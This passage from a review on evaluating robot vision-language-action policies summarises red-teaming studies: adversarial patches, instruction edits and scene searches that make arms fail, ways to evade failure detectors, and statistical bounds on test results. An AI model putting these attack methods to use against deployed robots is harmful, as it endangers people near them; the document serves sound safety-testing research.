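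They repeated this with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. The inserted activations made the arm do the recorded task in all 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random changes of the same size did so in 1 of 48. The team then moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to where the object had been and closed its gripper, whether or not anything was there.

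The researchers conclude that these layers hold positions on the bench rather than an idea such as "pick up the block", and that this explains why VLAs often fail when somebody moves an object slightly. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the same policy went to the moved object when nobody inserted old activations. Inserting them at every step also blocks much of the influence new images could have in correcting the movement. The finding still suggests a useful test for the workbench, in which the owner slides the scissors 12 centimetres from their usual place and sees whether the gripper follows them.

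### Warnings before a failure

Failure detectors come closest to a practical use of a policy's internals. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute a failure score from the activations of a VLA's final layer, using rollouts that people or a simulator have labelled as successes or failures. An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using successful rollouts, so that only a chosen share of future successes should trigger the alarm.

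A common measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In four simulated settings, the better version of *SAFE* averaged 0.78 on tasks it was not trained on, while the best alternative that used activations averaged 0.74.

Detectors that used only the policy's outputs sometimes did as well as *SAFE*. One has the policy propose several actions for the same observation and treats disagreement about the gripper as a warning. On new tasks with π0 in LIBERO, it scored 0.75 and *SAFE* 0.73. With π0-FAST, a related model, a method that checks whether successive action chunks agree scored 0.85 and *SAFE* 0.84. *SAFE* was well ahead in the other two settings, by 0.73 to 0.65 and by 0.85 to 0.74. It also adds almost no computing time, while drawing ten proposals made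 π0 about one and a half times slower. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses both activations and outputs, measuring how far the final-layer activations are from those in the training data and checking whether overlapping action chunks agree.

These scores don't show whether the alarm came in time. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested *SAFE* and counted an alarm only if it came no later than the first obvious mistake. The researchers plotted the share of failures caught in time against the share of successes that set off an alarm, stopping at 40% of successes, and reported the area under the curve as a percentage of the maximum possible. A detector that caught failures in time only as often as it flagged successes would score 20. With π0.5 in simulation, one version of *SAFE* scored 75.5 on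 familiar tasks and 34.9 on new ones. On a real robot, it scored 44.5 and 25.1.

Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed rollout before the mistake. They reasoned that training on later activations would teach it to recognise attempts that had already failed rather than those about to fail. It did better on new tasks in simulation with π0.5, scoring 47.9, but scored only 25.8 on the real robot. A language model identified the times of the mistakes from video, so these scores also depend on its accuracy.

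Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, asked how early a warning has to be for someone to act on it. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated tasks, then restarted failed rollouts from saved moments to find the point after which the policy almost never recovered. Using activations from before that point, their detector separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. At a low alarm threshold, it caught 88% of failures in time but also sounded in 64% of successful rollouts. At a high threshold, false alarms fell to 14% and timely warnings to 33%. Some of the detector's accuracy may come from recognising the task, since OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of rollouts on one task and 12% on another.

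When failures are rare, a detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the workbench arm fails in 100 of 1,000 rollouts, and a detector catches 60% of failures and flags 20% of successes. It raises 60 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so a quarter of its alarms are correct. If an attacker makes the arm fail in half its rollouts and the detector's two rates stay the same, that share rises to three quarters.

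An attacker may also change those rates. The guarantee on the threshold in *SAFE* holds only if future rollouts resemble the ones used to set it. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG to limit both false alarms and missed warnings. On familiar tasks, the method produced a guarantee in 7 to 10 of 14 runs, depending on the target, and both limits held in all of those runs. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the runs with a guarantee. Those new tasks were ordinary ones, whereas an attacker who knew the detector could look for a card that makes the arm drop the scissors while keeping the failure score low.

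### Proofs about small networks

For a small enough network, the weights can settle a question that no number of tests could. In the two-unit example, each unit is either at zero or not, so the network's output consists of straight lines:

$$y = \begin{cases} 12 - 4x & 0 \le x \le 0.5 \\ 2x + 9 & 0.5 \le x \le 3 \\ 6x - 3 & 3 \le x \le 4 \end{cases}$$

Each straight segment reaches its highest value at one of its ends, and the values at the ends here are 12, 10, 15 and 21 degrees. The elbow's target therefore never exceeds 21 degrees at distances from 0 to 4 centimetres. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing inputs one at a time cannot do. The same proof holds for the rescaled network, because it computes the same function.

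In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. For nearly all of them, the team proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Such proofs are difficult because each hidden unit can be either at zero or not, so 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations. Reluplex rules out most of these without checking each one, but Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids enormous computing times in the worst case.

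The size of network that can be verified depends on the question, because narrower questions are easier to settle. Later programs can check whether tiny changes in brightness alter the label of one photograph, even in networks with millions of weights. π0.5 has about 3 billion weights, and the owner's questions are much broader. "The elbow target stays below 90 degrees" is a statement about numbers, but "the blades never approach a hand" requires a definition of every image that contains a hand. It also concerns a whole rollout, so a proof would need a model of the arm, the bench and the cameras as well as the network. Li and colleagues list guarantees for whole trajectories among the field's open problems, and Liu and colleagues call for guarantees to extend beyond single frames.

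The owner can prove a more limited claim, that the elbow target never exceeds 90 degrees, with less work by adding a few lines of code after the policy to cap the target. Anyone can verify those lines, and the cap holds whatever the network returns.

### The claim and the evidence for it

Separating the claim from the evidence for it resolves much of the dispute. If the owner claims that printed cards make her robot arm drop the scissors off the bench in fewer than 1% of rollouts, she is making a claim about behaviour. It is therefore either true of both or false of both when two networks compute the same function, even if their weights differ. The first two premises support this much.

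But the evidence for the claim can come from anywhere. Rollouts are the most direct kind. The owner can also use gradients to choose which cards to try, the training data to find situations the policy never met, and a feature that fires whenever a card is in view to decide where to focus her remaining tests. Casper and colleagues are right that an auditor with all of this can learn more than one with only inputs and outputs. Testers often have to do without it for the reasons given in the third and fourth premises, but those reasons would no longer apply if developers opened their models or if comparison methods improved.

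This leaves open how much evidence from inside the policy should count. Researchers label features and set detector thresholds using rollouts with known outcomes. The owner most needs these features and detectors for inputs that nobody has tried, where their reliability is also unknown. A proof would avoid this problem but isn't feasible for a whole VLA, and for some backdoors even a complete examination of the weights may reveal nothing.

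Evidence from a policy's internals can also conflict with evidence from its behaviour. Suppose the feature for "the gripper is about to open" rises whenever the arm passes the edge of the bench, but the gripper has stayed shut in 500 rollouts. The rise may be harmless, or one unusual image may be enough to make the arm drop the scissors. There is no agreed rule for whether such a policy passes. The owner could search for scenes that push the feature higher. If the gripper opens in one of them, she knows the policy can fail this way, but if it never does, she still has to decide when to stop looking.

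Internals also matter for claims about how a policy will behave after it changes. The two small networks return the same angle for every distance, but training changes them differently. Suppose one training step at $x = 2$ raises the output by changing only the outgoing weights, each by 0.01 times its unit's value. The original network's output there goes from 13 to 13.10, and the altered one's goes from 13 to 13.18. At $x = 0$, which the training step didn't use, the original's output goes from 12 to 12.03 and the altered one's from 12 to 12.48. A flipped bit in memory would also affect them differently. If the owner trains her arm further on her own recordings, policies that matched in every test beforehand may no longer match.

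## How a policy is tested through its inputs and outputs

To test the workbench arm from outside, its owner needs a source of scenes and instructions, the policy inside its wrapper, a real or simulated robot, a failure criterion and a reset. The source sets where the scissors lie, how bright the lamp is and how the instruction is worded. It may be a fixed list, a program that draws scenes at random, or a search that uses earlier results.

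After each rollout, the reset returns the arm, the scissors and the lamp to a known state and clears any memory in the policy. A simulator can restore a saved state exactly, but on a real bench somebody has to put the scissors back by hand. Placing them a little more carefully after each failure would make the test easier as it goes on.

### What the tester sees

A tester who learns only whether each rollout succeeded gets one yes-or-no result from perhaps half a minute of robot time. She can repeat a scene and use the success rate as a finer score, but each repeat requires another rollout.

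If the tester also sees the actions, one chunk of 50 steps gives her 350 numbers. She can get a chunk by sending the policy an image, without moving a robot.

Some policies also compute action probabilities. Suppose a token-based policy gives "open the gripper" a probability of 1% with one card in view and 30% with another. If the program always picks the most probable token, the gripper stays shut both times, but the probabilities show which card came closer to making the arm drop the scissors. Flow-matching policies such as π0.5 don't output these probabilities, so a tester has to estimate them by sampling many actions for the same image.

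A tester learns the most from gradients, because a single calculation covers all 301,056 numbers in a pair of camera images. A tester who sees only actions could estimate the same gradient by changing one number at a time, but that takes 301,056 extra queries. π0 takes 73 milliseconds per query, so the extra queries would take about six hours, and the estimate would apply only to that pair of images.

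A tester who has a policy's weights can still test it as a black box. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, also count a system as a black box if it is too complex to reason about explicitly, and they include networks with millions or billions of parameters. A tester using a simulator may also know everything about the robot's surroundings, including every position and contact force, while knowing nothing about its policy.

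### How a search works

If the arm fails in one scene out of ten thousand, a tester who draws scenes at random will need ten thousand rollouts on average to see a failure. Corso and colleagues survey ways to find failures sooner in aircraft, cars and robots. The tester describes whatever she may vary by a list of numbers $x$. Running the policy under $x$ produces a trajectory $\xi = f(x)$, and a cost function $c$ measures how far that trajectory stayed from breaking the safety rule. The search looks for

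$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in X} c(x)$$

where $X$ is the range of conditions she allows. She chooses $c$ so that it falls below a threshold exactly when the rollout breaks the rule. If the rule is to avoid collisions, $c$ is often the miss distance, the closest that two objects came to each other.

Suppose a visitor can move the scissors up to 15 centimetres towards the edge of the bench and dim the lamp to as little as 20% of its normal brightness. The scissors usually lie 30 centimetres from the edge. A rollout fails if the arm carries their balance point past the edge at any moment, so the owner scores it by the smallest distance between the balance point and the edge, counting distances past the edge as negative. She runs two rounds of four scenes:

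| Round | Scissors moved towards edge (cm) | Lamp (% of normal) | Smallest distance from edge (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 80 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 40 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 35 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 30 | −1 |

She draws the first four scenes at random. An evolutionary method then keeps the two scenes with the smallest distances and draws new ones around their average, which is 8 centimetres and 35% brightness. The new scenes vary more in position than in brightness because the two it kept do too. The policy fails in the last new scene. She should run that scene several more times, since a policy that draws its actions at random may have failed by bad luck.

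Plain random sampling would have drawn the second four scenes from the whole range again, learning nothing from the first four. A third approach fits a model to the past scores. With $p$ for the distance moved and $b$ for the brightness, the first four scores fit

$$\hat{c} = 9 - p + 0.1\,b$$

This model predicts the lowest score, −4, with the scissors moved the full 15 centimetres and the lamp at 20%, so the owner tries that scene next. Suppose the arm doesn't move in such dim light. The scissors then stay 15 centimetres from the edge, so the prediction was badly wrong. She adds the result, fits the model again and tries a different scene. Methods of this kind usually reserve some rollouts for scenes unlike any tried so far, where the model has the least relevant data.

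In Corso and colleagues' general form, $x$ can change during the rollout, which makes the search much larger. A lamp that can take any of five settings at each of 200 steps has $5^{200}$, or about $10^{140}$, possible sequences.

They also distinguish finding any failure from finding the most likely one, which requires a probability for every $x$. These probabilities help when testing for accidents, since a dim lamp is common in the evening and a strobe light is rare. But a visitor who wants the scissors to end up on the floor can bring a strobe light, so in a security test the threat model has to set the limits of $X$.

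### What guidance adds to random trials

Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by acting as its opponent. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, did this by changing the shapes of objects. They began with a digital model of an object that a policy handled reasonably well, moved a few points on its surface and let the rest deform smoothly. Their program used only the results of simulated rollouts. In each round, it kept the shapes the policy handled least successfully and varied them further.

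One of the policies was Contact-GraspNet, which proposes where to grip an object based on its shape. The team tested it on 22 household objects, with 64 grasps per object in random positions. The worst shape the search found for each object reduced success by 76% on average, relative to the original shape. When the program moved the same points at random, the worst shapes reduced success by 65%. With a tight limit on how far the points could move, the worst shapes from the guided search still reduced success by 58%.

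These figures probably overstate the damage a little. The shape that scored worst among many did so partly because of bad luck in its 64 grasps, and only a fresh set of trials removes that bias.

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for scenes that make VLAs fail. They could turn objects to any angle, move and adjust a light, or choose where on the table an ordinary picture such as a barcode appears. Their evolutionary search tried ten scenes in each of 50 rounds. It scored each scene by how far the policy's actions departed from its normal ones, and added a large bonus if the task failed. The bonus matters because a policy can take an unusual path and still finish the task.

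This table gives the percentage of rollouts that failed, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The first figure in each pair is for random changes and the second is for the changes the search found. UniVLA is another open VLA.

| Policy | No change | Objects turned | Light | Picture on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56.0 / 83.0 | 38.0 / 63.0 | 33.0 / 71.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.0 / 68.0 | 26.0 / 48.0 | 21.0 / 56.0 |
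| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 / 88.0 | 12.5 / 34.5 | 14.3 / 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35.0 / 86.0 | 5.0 / 12.0 | 12.0 / 46.0 |

Guidance seems to add far more here than it did for Goel and colleagues, which may be partly because the random figures in this table describe typical random scenes. Goel and colleagues compared the worst shape from random changes with the worst from the guided search. That is the fairer measure of what guidance adds, because a tester who tries 500 random scenes will also report the worst ones.

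*Eva-VLA* shows how narrow a dangerous region can be. When objects were turned to the orientations the search found, π0.5 failed in 98% of rollouts on one group of tasks. When Liu and colleagues drew scenes from a region with the same centre but ten times as wide, it failed in 18%. The owner could run many random rollouts without landing in such a narrow region.

The rotation results are limited as evidence about the policies because the search could leave an object in any orientation, such as a cup on its side, and some of those scenes may be hard for any policy with that gripper. If the owner's search ends with the scissors wedged upright against the rim of the tray, she should check whether she can pick them up herself using the remote control.

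### Checking the results on real robots

Goel and colleagues 3D-printed some of the shapes they had found. One robot pushed a normal USB plug into a socket successfully in 90% of real trials. It succeeded in 9 of 40 trials (22.5%) with one altered plug and 22 of 40 (55%) with another, compared with 25% and 45% in the simulator. A different arm lifted a printed mustard bottle in 16 of 20 trials and its altered version in 6 of 20. It lifted a screwdriver in 18 of 20 trials and its altered version in 7 of 20. So these failures weren't products of the simulator, although the team printed only four altered shapes.

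They then retrained the plug policy in simulation, each time with the normal plug and one altered plug. Success on the altered plugs in real-world trials rose to 90% and 82.5%. These trials used the same plugs as the training, so they don't show how the retrained policies would do against a new search.

Real trials are slow, so Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked in *Predictive Red Teaming* how many a tester could replace with edited photographs. They studied two policies that picked up objects with a robot arm. Each succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. An image generator altered the opening camera images of recorded runs to show, for example, red light, a blue table or a person standing nearby. A second model checked that each edit matched the request.

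The team then fed 100 edited images per condition to each policy and measured how far its internal representation of each image was from those of familiar images. They set a distance threshold that flagged about 35% of normal images, to match the normal failure rate. They took the share of edited images above this threshold as the policy's predicted failure rate. This method needs more than black-box access because it uses the policy's intermediate computations.

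To check the predictions, the researchers ran more than 500 real trials, at least 20 for each policy in each of twelve conditions. The predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. The predicted order of the conditions was also roughly right, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. For example, the method correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would lower success much more than a person standing nearby. In the real trials, the new table height cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

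Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 19 points as roughly the noise to expect from 20 trials. That seems too high, because with a true success rate of 50%, chance in the 20 real trials and the 100 edited images would produce an average error of about 10 points. The predictions for the first policy are therefore about as accurate as the trials could show, and those for the second are noticeably worse.

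For the workbench, edited images could help the owner decide which conditions to try first. They can't show her what happens if somebody swaps the scissors for a heavier pair that looks the same. The method also doesn't search for new conditions, because the researchers chose all twelve in advance.

### With and without gradients

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker the policy's gradients and let it place one small coloured patch in the camera's view, but change nothing else. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 steps, so a patch that only shifts the output to a neighbouring step hardly affects the arm. The team therefore designed patches to make the movement as wrong as possible, turn it in the wrong direction, or push it towards a chosen value. They report that task failures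 rose by up to 100% in simulation and 43% in the real world.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared the two kinds of access more directly. Their attacker could also place a single patch, and wanted the robot to perform a chosen action, such as staying still. Their method, DURA, searches among natural-looking pictures. One version uses gradients, and the other sends images and instructions to the policy and sees only the actions that come back. They also tested Wang and colleagues' steering method, both as designed and in a version adapted to work from actions alone. The figures are percentages of simulated rollouts that failed:

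| | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary picture as patch | 39.5 | 20.8 |
| DURA, gradients | 100 | 100 |
| DURA, actions only | 86.0 | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues' steering, gradients | 99.8 | 58.0 |
| The same, adapted to actions only | 42.3 | 31.3 |

Han and colleagues' attack success rate counts every failed rollout, so it should be compared with the failure rate on the ordinary picture. The older method, adapted to actions, raised OpenVLA's failures by only about 3 percentage points over that baseline. A tester who knew only that method would have seen a very large gap between attacks that use gradients and attacks that use only inputs and outputs. With DURA, the gap is 14 points on OpenVLA, and there is none on π0-FAST. Much of the apparent advantage of gradients therefore came from the older method's poor search.

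However, failure rates cannot show a difference between attacks once they reach 100%. Han and colleagues also measured how often OpenVLA performed the attacker's chosen action. It did so in 25% of steps without a patch, 67% with a patch designed from actions alone and 82% with one designed from gradients. Gradients gave closer control of the arm, at least on this model. The team also tried a printed patch on a real arm putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view and resumed when they removed it, but this was a demonstration on one task and doesn't show how often the patch works.

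The clearest difference is in time. With gradients, DURA reached high failure rates within minutes. Without them, its default setting was 2,048 queries for each of 100 improvements to the patch, or 204,800 in total. At 73 milliseconds per query, that is about four hours of computing. If each query had been a 30-second rollout on a real arm, the queries would have taken 71 days. This is why seeing actions is so much more useful than seeing only successes and failures. A company that sells access to a policy could also notice 200,000 similar queries and block the customer.

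Any input a tester finds using gradients could also have been tried without them, so gradients can't reveal failures that a black-box search could never reach. They also help more with some searches than with others. Goel and colleagues point out that a tester usually can't compute gradients through a simulator. With the policy's own gradients, a tester can work out how a pixel affects the next action, but not how the shape of a scissor handle affects whether the grasp holds.

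The evidence therefore suggests that attacking without gradients takes more effort and gives less precise control, but it doesn't support a general figure for how much worse such attacks do. Only Han and colleagues compared the same method with and without gradients, and they did so on two models. Results from different studies are hard to compare because the attackers could change different things. In *Eva-VLA*, for example, OpenVLA failed in 71% of rollouts when the search moved an ordinary picture around the table, but the attacker couldn't design the picture.

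### Attacks that carry over to another policy

An attacker may not need any access to the policy in the owner's arm if an attack designed on one policy also works on another. Han and colleagues made patches using a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then tried them in simulation on versions trained for the LIBERO tasks. Patches made with one of Wang and colleagues' methods still made every rollout fail. Their steering method caused failures in 86.6% of rollouts, and DURA without gradients did so in 79.3%. These versions of OpenVLA are closely related, since they share a design and much of their training.

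Han and colleagues report only one result for a patch meant to carry over from other models to π0-FAST, and it is much weaker. UPA-RFAS, a 2026 method built for this purpose, made π0-FAST fail in 26.0% of rollouts, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary picture. This isn't enough to conclude that patches don't carry over between designs, because the result covers one method and comes from the developers of a rival method.

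Changes to instructions seem to carry over more easily from one policy to another. In *SABER*, the attacker can change only the instruction, by up to 200 characters. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write the edits, rewarding it when the edits made π0.5 fail a simulated task that π0.5 had completed with the original wording. They then tested the language model on 12 other tasks, with five rollouts of each, on π0.5 and five other VLAs. π0.5's success rate fell from 96.7% to 80.0%. The other five lost between 15 and 27 percentage points, although the language model had not been trained against them.

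Most of the loss came from LIBERO-Goal, one of the four groups of tasks, where average success fell from 100% to 51%. In the other groups it fell by 9 to 16 points. The tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so the policy can identify its task only from the instruction. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that VLAs give instructions less weight when the scene alone makes the goal clear. Reliance on the instruction may also explain why the edits work on other policies, since any policy that relies on the instruction will perform worse when the instruction is worse.

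Some of these failures may not be mistakes. Some of the permitted edits replace words, and an arm that fetches tape because its instruction now says "tape" has followed the instruction correctly. Training the attacker made it only slightly more effective at reducing success. An untrained general model, GPT-5 mini, reduced success by 14.5 points with the same editing tools, and the trained model reduced it by 16.7, a difference of about one rollout in 60. The trained model needed fewer than half as many character changes, which would make its edits harder to notice.

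The owner could use this in her own tests. If her arm runs a retrained π0.5 whose weights she can't see, she can look for scenes that make the public π0.5 fail, then try the worst ones on her bench. If any also make her arm fail, she has found those failures with little testing on the arm itself. If none do, she has learned only that those particular scenes don't make her arm fail.

### When a search finds nothing

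If the owner's evolutionary search runs for 50 rounds of four scenes and the scissors never pass the edge of the bench, that shows only that this search, with this budget, found nothing.

A search that finds no failures might have found some with a larger budget. In *Eva-VLA*, on one group of tasks, π0.5 failed in 18% of rollouts at the start of a search that varied how objects were turned, and in 93% after 40 rounds. In one of Han and colleagues' comparisons, DURA caused failures in 49% of rollouts with 128 queries per improvement and in 100% with 2,048.

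More queries don't make up for a poor method. In the same comparison, the older method adapted to actions stayed between 40% and 48% however many queries it had. A tester who used sixteen times as many queries and saw no change might have concluded that the policy couldn't be made to fail more often, even though another method with the same number of queries could make it fail every time.

The result also depends on the range $X$ that the search covers. *Eva-VLA* varied the light's position, spread and strength, and π0.5 failed in at most 14% of rollouts on any group of tasks. It did not vary the light's colour, though Majumdar and colleagues' method rated blue light among the three most harmful conditions for one of their policies. The owner's search varied only the scissors and the lamp, so it can't show how the policy responds to printed cards.

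She should therefore record the range, the method, the score and the number of rollouts along with the result, as well as the smallest distance between the scissors and the edge. If the scissors never came within 14 centimetres of the edge, none of the scenes tested came close to a failure. If they came within half a centimetre, she should run more rollouts on scenes similar to that one before she lets anyone stand there.

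The tester can't use the 200 rollouts to estimate how often the arm fails in ordinary use. The search chose most of those scenes because the arm had done badly in earlier ones, and estimating a failure rate requires scenes drawn with known probabilities.

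## What a finite number of test runs can show

To estimate how often the workbench arm drops the scissors over the edge in ordinary use, the owner has to draw scenes at random, with each kind of scene as likely as she expects it to be in that use, and count the failed rollouts. Even if the scissors reach the tray every time, the arm may still fail occasionally, and the highest failure rate she has to allow for depends on how many rollouts she ran.

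### Runs without a failure

Let $p$ be the chance that the arm fails in a scene drawn this way. The chance of $N$ clean rollouts in a row is then $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 5%, the arm has about an 8% chance of getting through 50 rollouts without a failure, so 50 clean rollouts don't rule out a 5% failure rate. By the usual convention, the owner rules out any $p$ that would have given her result less than a 5% chance. The largest $p$ that remains satisfies

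$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call $p_{\max}$ an upper bound at 95% confidence. This means that, whatever the arm's true failure rate, at most one in 20 testers who follow the method will get a bound below that rate. It doesn't mean that this particular arm's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

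If the arm completes 50 rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8%. With 300 such rollouts, the bound is 1.0%. To claim with the same confidence that the arm fails at most once in 10,000 rollouts, the owner needs about 30,000 rollouts without a failure.

For *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built stations that test policies on a real robot arm day and night. A fine-tuned vision-language model judges whether each rollout succeeded, and a separate learned policy puts the objects back. A station can run about 500 rollouts a day, so a test of 30,000 would take 60 days. On one especially productive day, a station ran about 850 and needed a person only three times. At that pace the test would take 35 days, and a single failure would make it longer.

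### When some runs fail

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. For $k$ failures in $N$ rollouts, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{N-j} = 0.05$$

With $k = 0$ this reduces to the earlier formula. The table gives the bound for several sizes of test:

| Rollouts | No failures | 1 failure | 3 failures |
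|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% | 60.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.078% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.026% |

If one rollout fails, a claim of less than 1% takes a test of about 470 rollouts instead of 300.

The same method gives a lower bound, and testers who want both bounds usually allow a 2.5% chance of error at each. Both bounds matter when the owner claims that an attack works. In the earlier example, the scissors fell on the floor in 9 of 100 scenes with the printed card and 4 of 100 with a blank one. The two ranges, 4.2% to 16.4% and 1.1% to 9.9%, overlap a good deal.

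Because she ran every scene with both cards, she can compare them more directly by counting the scenes where the scissors fell with only one of the cards. Suppose they fell with only the printed card in 9 scenes and with only the blank card in 4. If the printing had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 27% of the time.

### Twelve agents behind a query interface

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses these bounds to design an acceptance test for policies bought from another company. The buyer has only black-box access, sending the policy a state and receiving an action. The policies in the experiments were small networks that received numerical readings in a simulator, much simpler than a VLA.

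A run counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if the total safety cost exceeds a budget $d$:

$$F = \mathbf{1}\Big[\text{task not completed, or } \sum_t c_t > d\Big]$$

The team trained 12 agents, using four reinforcement-learning methods for each of three simulated robots: a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit, a car and a simple "point" robot. PPO and TRPO are standard methods, and each also has a version that penalises safety costs during training. GS and colleagues ran each agent 10,000 times in each test setting. To pass, an agent's upper bound on failures had to be at most 5%, at an overall confidence of 90%. These are six of the results without added noise:

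| Agent | Task not completed | Safety budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Rejected |
| Ant, TRPO with penalty | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Passed |
| Car, PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Rejected |
| Car, TRPO with penalty | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Rejected |
| Point, PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Rejected |
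| Point, TRPO with penalty | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Passed |

The other six agents failed the test. The PPO car completed its task in all 10,000 runs, so it would have had a perfect score if only completed tasks counted, but it exceeded its safety budget in nearly one run in five.

The car agent that failed in 4.6% of runs came much closer to passing. GS and colleagues tested each agent under nine combinations of noise in its readings and its actions. Each of the nine resulting bounds could be wrong, so they divided the permitted 10% chance of error by nine and calculated each bound at about 98.9% confidence. Without this correction the agent would have passed, because an ordinary 90% bound for 460 failures in 10,000 runs is 4.9%. The agent was rejected because the team couldn't rule out a failure rate above 5% with the confidence they required, which isn't evidence that its rate is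 above 5%. About 16,000 runs with the same share of failures would have been enough to rule that out.

The choice of safety budget mattered far more than the correction. During training, the penalty was set to keep an agent's safety cost below 25, but the test allowed 100. For the point agent that passed, GS and colleagues also averaged the bounds over nine settings with small disturbances and got 3.3% with a budget of 100, 19.9% with 50 and 47.5% with 25. The buyer therefore has to decide how much harm is acceptable before any count of failures is of much use.

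A pass also holds only for the conditions of the test. When the team added random noise to each reading, scaled to 5% of that reading's range, the same point agent's failure rate rose from 2.9% to 38.9%. Equivalent noise in its actions had little effect. The team also tried disturbances of nominally similar size that it called adversarial, and the failure rate stayed at about 3%. An attack that does so much less damage than random noise is either much smaller in practice or poorly targeted, so this result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform against a capable attacker.

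A bound can be valid but too loose to be useful. GS and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on each agent's average reward. The point agent averaged 21.7, but its lower bound was −278. The bound was so low because the formula assumes almost nothing about the rewards except their possible range, which was very wide.

### How many runs robotics papers report

Ten thousand runs are easy to do in a simple simulator but rare on a real robot. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often have time for only 10 to 60 hardware trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 to 40 as the usual number.

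*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that reported tests on a real robot, 19 didn't report the number of trials. In the 39 that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 and the median was 15. A policy that succeeds in all of 10 trials could still fail a quarter of the time.

Abuelsamen calculates that measuring one success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 rollouts. With 20 rollouts each, a tester can't reliably distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points. Running both policies on the same scenes helps, because neither gets an easier set. If the two policies get different results in 30% of scenes, about 57 matched pairs of rollouts are usually enough to detect a 20-point difference.

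By the same reasoning, if a printed card raises the arm's failure rate by 20 percentage points, the owner should usually be able to detect the effect by testing both cards in 57 scenes. She would seldom detect a card that works only one time in a hundred.

### Tests that stop early

A tester with little robot time may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but deciding when to stop based on the results changes what they mean. Suppose the owner wants to claim a failure rate below 5%, which takes 59 clean rollouts in a row, and she restarts the count whenever the arm fails. An arm that fails exactly 5% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but with unlimited restarts it will eventually pass, after about 390 rollouts on average. If she reports only the last 59, readers can't tell that she restarted.

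Testers make a milder form of the same mistake when they recalculate the bound after every batch and stop once it looks good enough. GS and colleagues suggest that testers could save effort by adding runs only while a pass still looks possible, but the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound may then no longer have its stated confidence. Abuelsamen points out that a test that stops early needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that hold at every possible stopping point at once.

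Snyder and colleagues designed a comparison, N-SCORE, that a tester may stop at any time. It works like a bet. The tester starts with a stake $X_0 = 1$ and, after the $n$-th pair of rollouts, updates it to

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[\,1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\,\big]$$

The scores $r_1$ and $r_0$ and the size of the bet, $\xi_n$, all lie between 0 and 1. The tester sets $\xi_n$ using only earlier results. If $r_1$ is no higher than $r_0$ on average, the stake doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check after every pair and stop once the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there.

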